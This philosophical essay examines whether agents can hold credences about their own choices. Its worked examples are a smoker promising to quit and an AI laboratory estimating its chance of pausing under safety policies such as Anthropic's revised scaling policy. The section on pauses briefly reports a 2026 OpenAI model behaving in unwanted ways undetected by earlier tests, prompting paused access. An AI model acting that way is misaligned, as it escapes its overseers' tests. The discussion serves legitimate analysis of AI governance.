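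They also object that the constraint can stop people from judging their own faults as they would judge someone else's. Suppose you are offered a job as a firefighter, but you are more cowardly and slightly weaker than the person who would otherwise get it. Your weakness would put the public at slightly greater risk even if you were brave, so public safety favours declining over the best course (accepting and being brave) as well as the worst (accepting and being cowardly). White's constraint therefore seems to exclude public safety altogether, including the much greater danger from your cowardice. White could perhaps reply that the two dangers are separate and the constraint excludes only the one from weakness, but this wouldn't help with the recital.

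Schwenkler and Bierson explain Pierre's mistake differently, using a distinction from Elizabeth Anscombe. Ordinary reasons concern good or bad results, while rules, rights and promises limit which actions a person may consider, and for what reasons. Pierre may not betray his friend for the sake of popularity, whatever he expects to do later. The professor is under no such restriction when the editor first asks him, so he can decline because he expects to fail, and he can weigh his free time too. Once he has accepted, he can't drop the review for a more interesting project just because he is more likely to finish that project. Schwenkler and Bierson call their position "something like a moderate actualism". They allow exceptions when the stakes are high, so a gambling addict may break a promise to attend a friend's party if it turns out to be at a casino.

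Their account gives the more plausible answer when *w* is 0.4 and the professor hasn't promised anything. But it seems to give little reason to criticize a professor who turns down every invitation because of a record he never tries to improve. White's suggestion about what he calls "agency-supporting" acts, such as agreeing to weekly deadlines, bears on this professor. White is inclined to think that a person should first look for the plan with the best hope of success and only then try to limit the harm from failing. He isn't sure this needs a separate principle, though, since agency-supporting acts also raise the expected value of trying.

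### Later acts and simultaneous acts

Actualists and possibilists both let the professor have a credence about whether he would write the review, but they disagree about what he may do with it. Actualists use it to determine what he ought to do given his evidence. Possibilists deny that it affects his unconditional obligation, but he still needs it to tell whether his conditional obligation applies.

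White explains why the crowding-out thesis doesn't apply to this credence. He accepts Spohn and Levi's point that option-credences don't help with the choice they concern, and adds that a person who got up because she would probably stay in bed would undermine the prediction she was acting on. But the woman deciding whether to telephone her mother isn't yet deciding what to say, so she can use a prediction about what she will say. Likewise, the professor has to answer the editor today, but the decisions about whether to write will come on many later days.

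Smith drew a similar distinction for reasons unrelated to betting or the nature of credence. In her 1978 example, Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt the traffic, though less badly if she accelerated. Suppose she will in fact change lanes without accelerating. She ought to accelerate if we take it as given that she will change lanes, and she ought to stay in her lane if we take it as given that she won't accelerate. But if she both accelerated and stayed in her lane, she would hit the truck.

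Smith concluded that we shouldn't take as given what a person is freely doing at the time in question. Jones should compare complete combinations of what she can do now, and the best combination is to stay in her lane and not accelerate. So there is good reason to ignore predictions of present conduct, even in a theory that relies on predictions of later conduct. This supports the distinction between present and later choices, but only as a limit on how Jones may use the prediction. It doesn't show that she can't have a credence about whether she is about to change lanes.

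Hieronymi argues that people are entitled by default to rely on their own agency. Until events show that this reliance is misplaced, a person can go straight from her reasons for doing something to a decision. A reviewer who has always delivered can therefore accept without estimating *w*. Someone who has delivered two reviews out of ten has presumably lost that entitlement, at least for reviews.

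The strong thesis does rule out a forecast by the professor who would accept in bad faith. If he decided today to write the review, he would write it, so he is already choosing what he will do later, like a Ulysses who is certain of keeping to his plan. If he tells the editor that he won't write it, he is announcing a decision, and she can ask him to change that decision.

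## Promising today to stop smoking

A smoker who promises to quit is harder to classify as deciding or forecasting than the professor who had already made up his mind not to write. Suppose a woman promises a friend that she will never smoke again. She will have to refuse every cigarette in the future, but she is making up her mind about them now. If people may predict all their future acts, she may predict whether she will keep her promise, but if they may not predict what they are currently deciding, it seems that she may not.

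### Two meanings of "present"

Defenders of the crowding-out thesis usually apply it only to present acts or choices. An act can count as present because the person is performing it now, or because she is deliberating about it now. Both conditions hold when a diner orders wine, but only the second holds when a smoker decides on Sunday whether to give up smoking for the rest of her life.

The second meaning fits the thesis better, as the concert ticket example showed. Rabinowicz's weak and strong theses, as Levi quotes them, are about options "among which his choice is being made", and neither specifies when the person will carry them out. So the thesis applies if the smoker is deciding on Sunday whether to cancel a magazine subscription with effect from June, when she won't need to do anything more.

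She can't cancel smoking in the same way. Someone may offer her a cigarette at a wedding in June, and she can't refuse it on Sunday. By Levi's standard, something is an option for her only if she is certain that she would carry it out if she chose it. On Sunday she can choose to make the promise and throw away her cigarettes, but stopping for good isn't yet one of her options, so the thesis doesn't rule out her predicting it. However, she would describe herself as deciding whether to stop smoking, not whether to promise to.

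### The odds

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) uses a smoker like her as its main example. She reads in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they stop for good. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an average of eight to ten attempts would mean a chance of 10 to 12.5 per cent each time. This is only a rough guide, because the journal's remark is old, gives no average, and leaves out smokers who never stop. In what follows, her chance is assumed to be 20 per cent.

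She can't improve on this figure by pointing out that she has made a serious decision. The ex-smokers who failed several times had presumably decided to stop too, and Marušić stipulates that failure remains likely even after a serious decision. He also supposes that she has no track record of her own and about average willpower.

If addiction left her no choice, she could treat her chances like those of winning a lottery. But Baumeister (2017) reviewed research on addicted smokers and found that their smoking keeps many signs of voluntary behaviour and that they generally seem able to quit. *Don't try to quit cold turkey* objects that an English health campaign undermined smokers' sense of agency by telling them not to try stopping without help. On Marušić's test, something is up to a person if she could fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Stopping smoking passes this test, but getting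 into Yale Law School doesn't, because an applicant can do her best and still lose to better ones.

Marušić thinks the smoker faces a dilemma. If she believes she will quit, she goes against her evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, her decision isn't serious. A serious decision affects what she does next, for instance telling her family that she won't smoke any more, or asking a restaurant to move her booking to the non-smoking section. She has little reason to move the booking if she expects to be smoking by then. Marušić also argues that a decision is meant to settle what she will do, and it doesn't settle this for her if she thinks she probably won't do it.

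The problem remains even when the credence is high. Marušić imagines someone at his wedding who is 66 per cent confident of staying with his spouse for life. If he were 66 per cent confident that a friend's train would be on time, he couldn't sincerely say that it would be, and a marriage vow surely requires at least as much confidence as a remark about a train. The problem is much worse for the smoker, whose credence is only 20 per cent.

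We can test possible solutions by asking what she can tell her friend. It sounds wrong to say "I will quit, and it is 20 per cent likely that I will." Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, find a similar fault even when the odds are good. They think a runner has an incoherent view of her future if she says she will run a marathon, though there is a 20 per cent chance that she won't.

### Promising only to try

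The smoker could accept the odds and promise only to try. She can easily say, "I'll try to quit, and I have about a one in five chance," but her friend may ask what trying involves.

Marušić thinks that a promise to try will be either too hard or too easy to keep, whatever trying means. If it means refusing every cigarette, however much the smoker wants it, she will keep trying for a year only if she doesn't smoke for a year, so her chance of keeping this promise is also 20 per cent. If she can give up trying whenever she badly wants a cigarette, she has promised almost nothing, and *Promising to Try* (2015) calls her commitment inadequate.

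There is some room between these extremes. She could promise to see a doctor this week and to telephone her friend before she buys any cigarettes. Suppose that she is 80 per cent likely to do both, and that her chance of quitting is 30 per cent if she does and 5 per cent if she doesn't. Her overall chance is then

0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25,

which is better than before, and she can expect to keep her promise. Marušić says that no single condition would make a promise both substantial and easy to keep. This promise isn't easy, since she may find it hard to make the call when she wants a cigarette, but she will probably keep it and it will do her some good.

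Her friend may still think that she has promised something different, since she could make the call, buy the cigarettes and truthfully say that she had kept her word. That may be acceptable when she has volunteered to give up smoking for her own sake. But a bridegroom's offer to attend counselling would be a poor substitute for a promise to be faithful. So promising to take steps is sometimes sensible, but it doesn't explain how anyone can sincerely promise the difficult thing itself.

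### Believing that she will because she has decided to

Marušić's own solution is that she should believe she will quit if it is rational for her to decide to. Because stopping is up to her, he thinks she should decide whether she will smoke again instead of predicting it. Her reasons for and against smoking then determine both what she should do and what she should believe about her future.

Marušić and Schwenkler compare the smoker's belief that she will stop with a forecast about a politician. A forecaster needs evidence about whether a candidate will enter a race, because the candidate's decision doesn't depend on the forecaster's reasoning, whereas what the smoker does is supposed to depend on her own. Her belief resembles the self-fulfilling beliefs in Joyce's account of choosing a wine, except that Marušić requires only that it aim at its own fulfilment. If she starts smoking again,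 her belief will have been false, but she may still have been right to hold it.

The smoker also can't treat a change of mind like bad luck. An injured ankle would give the marathon runner a reason to stay at home, so her plan can allow for it. According to Marušić and Schwenkler, merely wanting to skip the race would give her no reason, so she can't decide to run *unless she doesn't feel like it*. This is a little too strong, and Marušić had said in a note to his 2012 paper that wanting to do something always gives a person some reason to do it. But the smoker's case doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because she knows on Sunday that she will want cigarettes and has decided that this isn't a good enough reason to smoke them.

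On this view, she tells her friend "I will quit" without mentioning the 20 per cent. She still uses the evidence, but as information about how hard quitting will be. It may lead her to buy nicotine patches and stay out of bars, and can help her decide whether quitting is worth the effort.

*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* illustrates the appeal of this view with a man who has come into a large sum of money and says he will probably gamble it away at the racetrack. When you tell him he ought to save it, he agrees and explains that he was only making a prediction. Something is wrong with his answer, even if the prediction is accurate. The smoker avoids the question in the same way if her friend asks whether she is going to quit and she replies only that one in five people do.

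One difficulty with Marušić's solution is that he and Schwenkler don't think the smoker *knows* she will quit. They compare her with someone who does a long calculation correctly but doesn't know the answer, because he has evidence that people like him often make mistakes. She likewise doesn't know that she will quit, because the odds are against it. She should therefore be prepared to say "I will quit, but I don't know whether I will", which sounds only slightly better than the remark she was trying to avoid.

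Acting on the belief raises another difficulty. Suppose an insurer offers her two one-year life policies, one for 500 and one for 300 that becomes void if she smokes. If she believes outright that she will quit, she should buy the cheaper one. But on the evidence it is 80 per cent likely to become void, and she has children, so most people would advise her to pay the extra 200. Marušić can agree, since he says nobody can reason well about what to do while ignoring the evidence. But he also treats planning for failure as a sign that a decision isn't serious. He would have to explain why she may allow for failure when she buys insurance but not when she books a table.

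*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* reconstructs a further argument from Marušić's book *Evidence and Agency* (2015). Its premise is that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one may well not do it. So if the smoker bases her belief about whether she will quit on the odds, she can't rationally intend to quit, however good her reasons are. The strength of her reasons would then depend on how well they predict her behaviour, yet her children's need for a healthy mother is just as important even if she is likely to fail.

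White, who wrote *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*, replies that the odds can affect her decision without affecting how important her reasons are. If quitting is worth 100 to her and the attempt costs 5, then a 20 per cent chance gives the attempt an expected value of

0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15,

so it is worth making. If quitting were worth only 10, the attempt would have an expected value of −3. Her reasons for quitting make the difference, and she can act on them without believing that she will succeed. This answers Marušić's complaint about the weight of her reasons. It doesn't show that she can sincerely promise to quit, because an attempt can be worth making even if she has promised nobody that it will succeed.

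### Holding both a decision and a forecast

The remaining possibility is that she decides to quit, believes that she probably won't, and keeps the decision separate from the belief. This relies on a distinction that Stuart Hampshire and H. L. A. Hart gave an early account of in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (1958). A person can be certain of what she will do because she has decided to do it, without having studied her past behaviour. If she claims the same certainty by induction from that behaviour, she implies that her acts will be "in some sense, or to some degree, involuntary" (quoted in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*).

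That passage is about predicting with certainty, and the smoker is far from certain that she will fail, since she gives herself a 20 per cent chance of success. She could also accept that what she does when she craves a cigarette will be involuntary to some degree, and still hold herself responsible for it. So Hampshire and Hart's remark gives her a reason not to treat her relapse as inevitable, but no reason to abandon her estimate.

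Hieronymi takes from Hampshire's later work the picture of prediction and decision as two ways of forming a view of one's future. She argues against putting them in separate "standpoints", as philosophers influenced by Kant often do. In her view, people confuse how likely something is with whether it depends on their decisions. Her example is a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness, whatever the patient does. The outcome is uncertain, but the patient has no decision to make about it and should plan around it. The opposite case is the job that one is sure of taking but must still decide to take.

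Even with a credence of 20 per cent, therefore, whether the smoker relapses still depends on what she decides. If she planned for her relapse exactly as the patient plans for his illness, she would be mistaken about what she controls, but her credence would not be the error.

This makes it easier to see how she can have both a decision and a forecast, but the two still conflict. Hieronymi is mainly interested in what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they think they should. The smoker's case is unhappy because her reasons support quitting, while her evidence suggests that she will keep smoking. Hieronymi compares this to having strong evidence both that a butler is guilty and that he is innocent. A detective can put off judgement, but the smoker can't put off deciding for long, and she can't put it off at all if her friend wants a promise tonight.

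Hieronymi's preferred remedy is a strategy that changes the forecast, such as a side bet that makes failure more expensive. She suggests in a note that people may be entitled to give themselves the benefit of the doubt, so a strategy that wouldn't persuade a bookmaker might still persuade the smoker. If no strategy works, the smoker can settle for something less than quitting, or she can resolve to quit in spite of the forecast. Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible for Professor Procrastinate to resolve to write the review in spite of a similar forecast, because it would be better to decline. The smoker has a stronger case for resolving anyway, because if she fails, she will be smoking again, as she would have been if she hadn't tried, whereas the professor's failure leaves the editor worse off than a refusal would.

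Hieronymi sees a defect in having to plan around one's own later decisions, even with a good strategy, because it means that one can't simply count on oneself to make them well. She regards this as ordinary weakness of will rather than bad faith. Unlike Marušić, she thinks that evidence of weakness may support a prediction as well as help with planning, but she adds that she may therefore still need to answer his problem. Her paper, still a draft in April 2026, doesn't claim to settle how a person can sincerely promise to do something she expects not to do.

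### What a promise tells the friend

The smoker can express both her decision and her forecast if she chooses the right words. "I intend to quit, but I'll probably fail" sounds normal. "I will quit, but I probably won't" sounds as odd as the version with the percentage, and Marušić, like Liu and Price, sees a parallel with Moore's paradox.

Marušić thinks the second remark is acceptable only because "I intend" expresses less than a full intention there. He borrows Richard Holton's idea of a partial intention, which a person can have towards one of several ways of reaching a goal. Marušić may be right about someone who hasn't quite made up her mind, but he doesn't seem right about a smoker who has thrown away her cigarettes, told her family and bought patches. Michael Bratman's view, that a person can intend something without believing she will do it, fits her better.

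A promise may require more than an intention, since other people rely on it. Marušić points out that "I promise to quit" and "I will quit, I promise" make the same promise, and that the second plainly states that the speaker will quit. If speakers have to believe what they state, a smoker who makes the promise in either form has to believe that she will quit. According to *The Promising Puzzle*, if people should promise only what their evidence gives them reason to expect, they shouldn't make many of their most important promises, including promises to be faithful.

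Liberman, in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, gives a different account, in which a promise expresses that the speaker has resolved to do something. The smoker can then be sincere if her resolve is real, whatever she thinks of her chances. She might say, "I promise to stop. Most people who promise that start again, and I've no reason to think I'm different." This may discourage her friend, but it tells the friend that the smoker has made up her mind and how far to rely on her stopping.

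This seems the best of the three solutions, though it doesn't make the original sentence acceptable. If the smoker says "I will quit", her friend will normally take this as an assurance, which she then withdraws by mentioning the 20 per cent. If she says she has decided to quit, she can give the odds without contradicting herself. But her friend then receives a weaker assurance than a promise usually gives, and Marušić can fairly say that a bride or bridegroom would want more.

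### What she settles on Sunday

The smoker can treat quitting as several acts. She can settle some of it on Sunday, but most of it depends on choices she will make later.

| Part of quitting | When she settles it | Does the strong thesis rule out a credence on Sunday? |
|---|---|---|
| Making the promise and throwing away her cigarettes | Sunday | Yes, while she is deciding |
| Telling her family on Monday, if she is sure to do it once she has decided | Sunday | Yes, while she is deciding |
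| Refusing a cigarette at the wedding in June | June | Not directly |
| Not smoking for a year | Over the whole year | Not directly |

The last two rows are marked "not directly" because a gap in her credences about the promise spreads to whatever depends on it, as the gap about tonight's pizza spread to next Tuesday's. She can still compare her chance of lasting the year if she promises (say 20 per cent) with her chance if she doesn't (say 4 per cent), which is what she needs to decide whether the promise is worth making.

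Dividing the year into weeks shows why she can be confident about each later choice and still expect to fail. If she has a 97 per cent chance of getting through any week in which she hasn't yet smoked, her chance of getting through all 52 is

0.97⁵² ≈ 0.205.

A real smoker's risk probably varies from week to week, but the calculation partly explains the appeal of giving up a week at a time. She can promise not to smoke this week and expect to keep that promise. But she will have to promise again next Sunday, and she can't promise all 52 weeks now with the same confidence.

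Once she has promised and thrown away her cigarettes, she is no longer deliberating about whether to do so. The crowding-out thesis then allows her a credence of 0.2 that she will last the year. But it still sounds wrong to tell her friend "I will quit, and it is 20 per cent likely that I will". The thesis therefore can't explain why this sounds wrong. Marušić and Schwenkler likewise think that no writer on the thesis except Vavova has quite addressed their problem, because the others don't distinguish what decision theory requires from what an ordinary agent needs. Levi and Spohn ask whether a person needs a probability for the choice she is making, whereas Marušić asks what she must believe to commit herself to later choices that she can't make yet.

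She would be mistaken to think that Sunday's decision had made those choices for her. Hieronymi describes a gambler of Sartre's who makes the same mistake by treating his decision to stop gambling as if it would settle his future without further effort. The smoker will have to choose again when someone offers her a cigarette at the wedding. According to the strong thesis, she will then have no credence about whether she will accept it. Those who reject the thesis will say that she can have such a credence, but it would not excuse accepting the cigarette. The high chance of a relapse was a reason on Sunday to buy patches and ask her friend for help, but it is no reason to smoke in June.

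## An AI laboratory's probability of its own later pause

The smoker who makes a promise on Sunday will have to keep it herself in June, but a company that makes a promise may be run by other people by the time it has to act. AI laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, face this problem when they announce the conditions under which they would stop work. Suppose a journalist asks one of them, "How likely are you to pause within a year?" She means a temporary stop in developing its most capable systems because they have become too dangerous.

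We can treat the laboratory as a single agent, as people do when they say that a company believes or intends something. Its situation can change a good deal in a year. Perhaps nobody there is discussing a pause today. In the spring its managers may write a policy on when to pause, and in the autumn they may meet to decide whether to do it. The journalist could ask the same question each time, but a probability given in reply would mean something different at each stage.

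### Before the policy, during the drafting and at the decision

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the laboratory would have a strong reason to pause if a test showed that one of its systems could help people make biological weapons. Call this test result the trigger. The laboratory thinks the trigger has a 0.3 chance of occurring within the year. It puts the chance of a pause at 0.6 if the trigger occurs and at 0.05 if it doesn't, since something unforeseen might also lead to a pause. The chance of a pause is then

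0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.035 = 0.215.

While nobody is discussing a pause, all three figures are forecasts. The 0.6 is about what managers will decide after seeing a future test result, when rivals may be further ahead or behind than they are now. Under the crowding-out thesis, the laboratory can have these credences because it isn't deliberating about a pause. Ramsey thought a person could predict her own future acts only by dissociating her future self from her present one. That is easier for a company because its later managers may be different people.

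Now suppose the managers are writing the policy. They are choosing between a strict rule, under which the laboratory must pause after the trigger until it has certain safeguards, and a loose rule, under which managers must meet and consider a pause. They think the chance of a pause after the trigger would be 0.85 under the strict rule and 0.35 under the loose one. If the laboratory is equally likely to adopt either rule, the chance of a pause after the trigger is

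0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.6.

This is the same 0.6 as before, but it now depends on a credence of 0.5 about a choice the laboratory is making. The strong thesis rules out that 0.5, so the laboratory also loses the 0.6 and the 0.215, just as the diner lost her forecast for next Tuesday's pizza when she opened tonight's menu. It can still give the journalist a separate answer for each rule:

- With the strict rule, the chance of a pause within the year is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.035 = 0.29.
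- With the loose rule, it is 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.035 = 0.14.

These answers are also more useful to the managers than 0.215, because they show how much difference the choice of rule would make.

If the managers adopt the strict rule, the chance of a pause after the trigger rises from 0.6 to 0.85. The rise comes from their decision, not from learning anything new about the laboratory, so the new figure is partly a commitment. It is also partly a forecast, because later managers might break or change the rule. If the journalist asks why the figure is as high as 0.85, the managers can give their reasons for adopting the rule, but to explain why it isn't 1 they need evidence about how companies treat such rules.

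A laboratory that was certain its later managers would obey the strict rule would be like a Ulysses who is certain he will keep to his plan. By Levi's standard, pausing if the trigger occurred would be part of what the laboratory chose in choosing the rule. On the strong thesis, it could then have no credence about whether it would pause after the trigger until it had finished drafting.

Finally, suppose the trigger has occurred and the managers are meeting to decide whether to pause. On the strong thesis, the laboratory has no credence that it will decide to pause today. It can still say a little about the year as a whole. Suppose it thinks that, if it decides against a pause today, there is a 0.1 chance that it will pause later in the year. If *p* is the chance that it pauses today, the chance of a pause within the year is

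*p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9*p*.

Without a value for *p*, the laboratory can say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 1.

People who reject the thesis will accept that the laboratory can have a value for *p*. But they can agree that the managers shouldn't treat the likelihood of a pause as a reason to pause, or its unlikelihood as a reason to go ahead. The old figure of 0.6 was a forecast of how the managers would respond to the reasons for and against pausing, and they now have to respond to those reasons. If a spokeswoman tells the journalist "about 60 per cent" during the meeting, the journalist will probably take her to be reporting which way the discussion is going. Liu and Price's version of the thesis allows that kind of credence because it comes from the managers' own deliberation.

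### What would count as a pause

To give any of these answers, the laboratory has to know what the journalist would count as a pause. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for good results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), other research and product work continued. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests went ahead.

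OpenAI has also described much smaller pauses. In July 2026, it reported that it had given some staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. When the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed, the company paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes the company's standing rule for security alerts. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the teams responsible to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

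If one interrupted training run counts as a pause, a company with such a rule will almost certainly pause within a year. If the journalist means stopping all work on more capable systems for six months, then even the August pause doesn't count, and the chance may be very small. The same laboratory could honestly answer 0.99 or 0.02, depending on which she means, so she should specify which activities have to stop and for how long.

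The August pause also suggests that forecasters shouldn't look only at written triggers. Fortune links the pause to a hack of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI mentioned the critical threshold for cybersecurity in its risk policy and rapid progress in its internal research, and said it had wanted to take the time it needed to meet its own safety standards. A forecaster who had listed only the conditions that required the company to stop might have missed a pause that it chose for reasons like these. Therefore, 0.05 is probably too low for the chance of a one- or two-week pause without the trigger.

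It is less clear how far this evidence extends to longer pauses. Fortune reports that the new safeguards would add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of OpenAI's training, and that OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". The company was therefore willing to give up something for safety, but a pause of several months would cost far more and give rivals time to overtake it.

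### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that Claude's maker, Anthropic, published in September 2023, contained something close to the strict rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

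Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. According to GovAI, Anthropic kept all its existing protections.

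Both remaining commitments to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and it has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

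With invented figures, we can estimate how much the commitment about having a lead adds to the chance of a pause. Suppose Anthropic has a 0.4 chance of building a highly capable model within a year, a 0.2 chance of a clear lead if it does, and a 0.5 chance of lacking the safety argument if it has both. The chance that it would have to delay is then

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04.

This commitment would do little to make a pause likely, even if Anthropic were certain to keep it. The company may also pause when it has no obligation to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This is of little help to a forecaster, because managers can strongly consider a pause and then decide against it.

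The history of the policy is better evidence, because it helps a forecaster judge how long a strict rule is likely to last. Anthropic issued seven revised versions between March 2025 and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and only the February revision removed the pledge to pause. But none of the versions it replaced during that time had been in force for a full year. Suppose our laboratory's 0.85 for the strict rule came from a 0.8 chance that the rule would still be in force when the trigger occurred. It thought that later managers would then pause with a probability of 0.95, or 0.45 if the rule had gone:

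0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85.

If the laboratory concludes from Anthropic's history that its own rule has only an even chance of surviving, the 0.85 falls to 0.7, and the chance of a pause within the year falls from 0.29 to 0.245.

### Who decides whether the trigger has occurred

The laboratory usually defines the trigger and judges whether its models meet it, but the sum treats the trigger as an event outside the laboratory's control. For example, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI systems that automate research in April and July 2026. The original threshold was the point where a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. The April revision specified that this meant faster progress in AI overall, not more productive researchers. Under the July revision, a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been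 dramatically slower without AI tools.

The judgements are also hard to make. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross an earlier research threshold, but said confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

A strict rule may influence these judgements. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives his personal views of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models hadn't crossed them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

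If he is right about the pressure, the laboratory can't change the chance of a pause after the trigger and assume that the chance of the trigger will stay the same. Suppose that under the strict rule its staff become so reluctant to declare the trigger that the chance of their declaring it falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The chance of a pause is then

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.13,

which is slightly less than the 0.14 under the loose rule. A fall that large may be unrealistic, and a laboratory could guard against it by letting outsiders judge the test. But the example shows that a stricter rule doesn't necessarily make a pause more likely.

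Karnofsky gives no number, but he doesn't believe that any leading AI company will pause or significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's two-week pause in August doesn't contradict this, since it was short and a company can pause for other reasons. METR, the research organization with which he developed the idea of such policies in 2023, had suggested that companies include an exception. A company could keep developing its models if others were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it openly admitted the danger.

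Karnofsky makes an ordinary prediction about other companies, but his claim about Anthropic is harder to classify because he was helping to rewrite the rule that would have required it to pause. He reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the high thresholds within two years. He thinks the company could not have achieved the protections the old policy seemed to require in that time without stopping or drastically slowing its work, perhaps for years. He argues that doing so unilaterally would have been a mistake.

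These considerations are evidence that Anthropic wouldn't have paused, but they are also reasons for deciding that it shouldn't. Moran's account of transparency would lead us to expect this of someone who is still helping to make the decision, since such a person answers the question "Will we pause?" by considering whether to pause. However, Karnofsky couldn't settle the matter alone, because the board has to approve changes to the policy. He also thinks that a lone pause to raise the alarm could be Anthropic's best option in some circumstances.

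### How announcing the number can change it

Once a laboratory publishes its probability, other people may act on it. Customers who expect a pause may arrange to use another company's models, which makes the pause easier. Rivals may prepare to pause too, or they may see a chance to get ahead, as Karnofsky expects some would. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that after Anthropic dropped its pledge, many outsiders came to expect that it would make some effort but do nothing that much interfered with its business plans. Such low expectations can make it easier for a company not to pause, because fewer people will be surprised or angry.

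Suppose that if the laboratory announces a probability *q*, the chance of a pause becomes

0.2 + 0.5*q*.

The laboratory may have been right to put the chance of a pause at 0.215 before announcing anything. But announcing 0.215 raises the chance to about 0.31, so the announcement is too low. If it announces 0.8, the chance is 0.6, so the announcement is too high. Announcing *q* makes the chance 0.2 + 0.5*q*, so an accurate announcement has to satisfy *q* = 0.2 + 0.5*q*, which gives *q* = 0.4. The laboratory could find this figure by repeatedly changing its announcement to match the resulting chance. If it starts with 0.2, the chance becomes 0.3, and if it then announces 0.3, the chance becomes 0.35. Each correction halves the remaining error.

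In other cases, more than one number would be accurate. Suppose people treat any figure of 0.5 or more as a pledge and hold the laboratory to it, so that the chance of a pause is 0.8 if *q* is at least 0.5 and 0.1 if *q* is lower. Either 0.8 or 0.1 would then be accurate if announced, so the laboratory can't choose between them by accuracy. It has to decide whether it wants to make a pause likely. It is in the same position as Antill's believer, who can be right whichever of two self-fulfilling beliefs she adopts, even though the pause may be months away.

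There may also be no accurate probability for the laboratory to announce. Suppose that if it announces 0.5 or more, its investors threaten to leave and the managers decide not to pause. If it announces less than 0.5, its safety researchers threaten to resign and the managers pause. The chance of a pause is then 1 if the laboratory announces 0.3 and 0 if it announces 0.7. The least inaccurate announcement is 0.5, which is still off by 0.5 because the chance of a pause is then 0.

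In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, Askell describes a person who behaves like this laboratory. Researchers have a machine that predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy. One of their subjects, Bob, likes to rebel. If the machine gives an action a probability of 50 per cent or more, he doesn't do it, and otherwise he does. The machine can predict Bob well as long as he doesn't see the prediction. Once the researchers show it to him, either the machine is wrong or Bob fails to rebel.

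Askell concludes that we can't always predict a free agent, even if we have full information about the agent and the agent doesn't decide at random. This claim is weaker than the crowding-out thesis because it allows that people can often predict their own choices, but stronger because it also applies to predictions by other people. It therefore affects an outside forecaster as much as the laboratory if the managers read her forecast and react to it, whether or not they are deliberating when she publishes it.

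The laboratory could avoid the problem by keeping its number secret, since the investors and researchers can't react to a figure they never see. A private credence of 0.215 may then be perfectly accurate. Secrecy doesn't help if the managers react to their own expectations, for instance by resolving to pause whenever they notice that they probably won't. Askell imagines a person, Bob, who reacts to his own predictions in this way. One possible reply is that such a person can't keep acting against his predictions forever, because between forming an intention and acting on it, he may be unable to avoid predicting accurately what he is about to do.

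Perfect rebellion is also unusual. Threats from investors and researchers would normally make the managers more or less likely to pause, rather than completely reverse their decision at exactly 0.5. Suppose the chance of a pause is 0.9 for any announcement up to 0.4, falls steadily as the announced figure rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and is 0.1 for anything higher. Then announcing 0.5 is accurate, because the chance of a pause is then 0.5. In general, at least one accurate announcement exists if the chance never jumps as the announced figure *q* changes. The chance can't be below *q* at *q* = 0 or above *q* at *q* = 1, so it must equal *q* for some value from 0 to 1.

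Even then, the laboratory may not find the accurate number by trial and error. If it first announces 0.45, the chance of a pause becomes 0.7. If it then announces 0.7, the chance falls to 0.1, and announcing 0.1 raises the chance to 0.9. After that, its corrections alternate between 0.9 and 0.1. It would have to understand how people react and calculate the accurate number before announcing anything.

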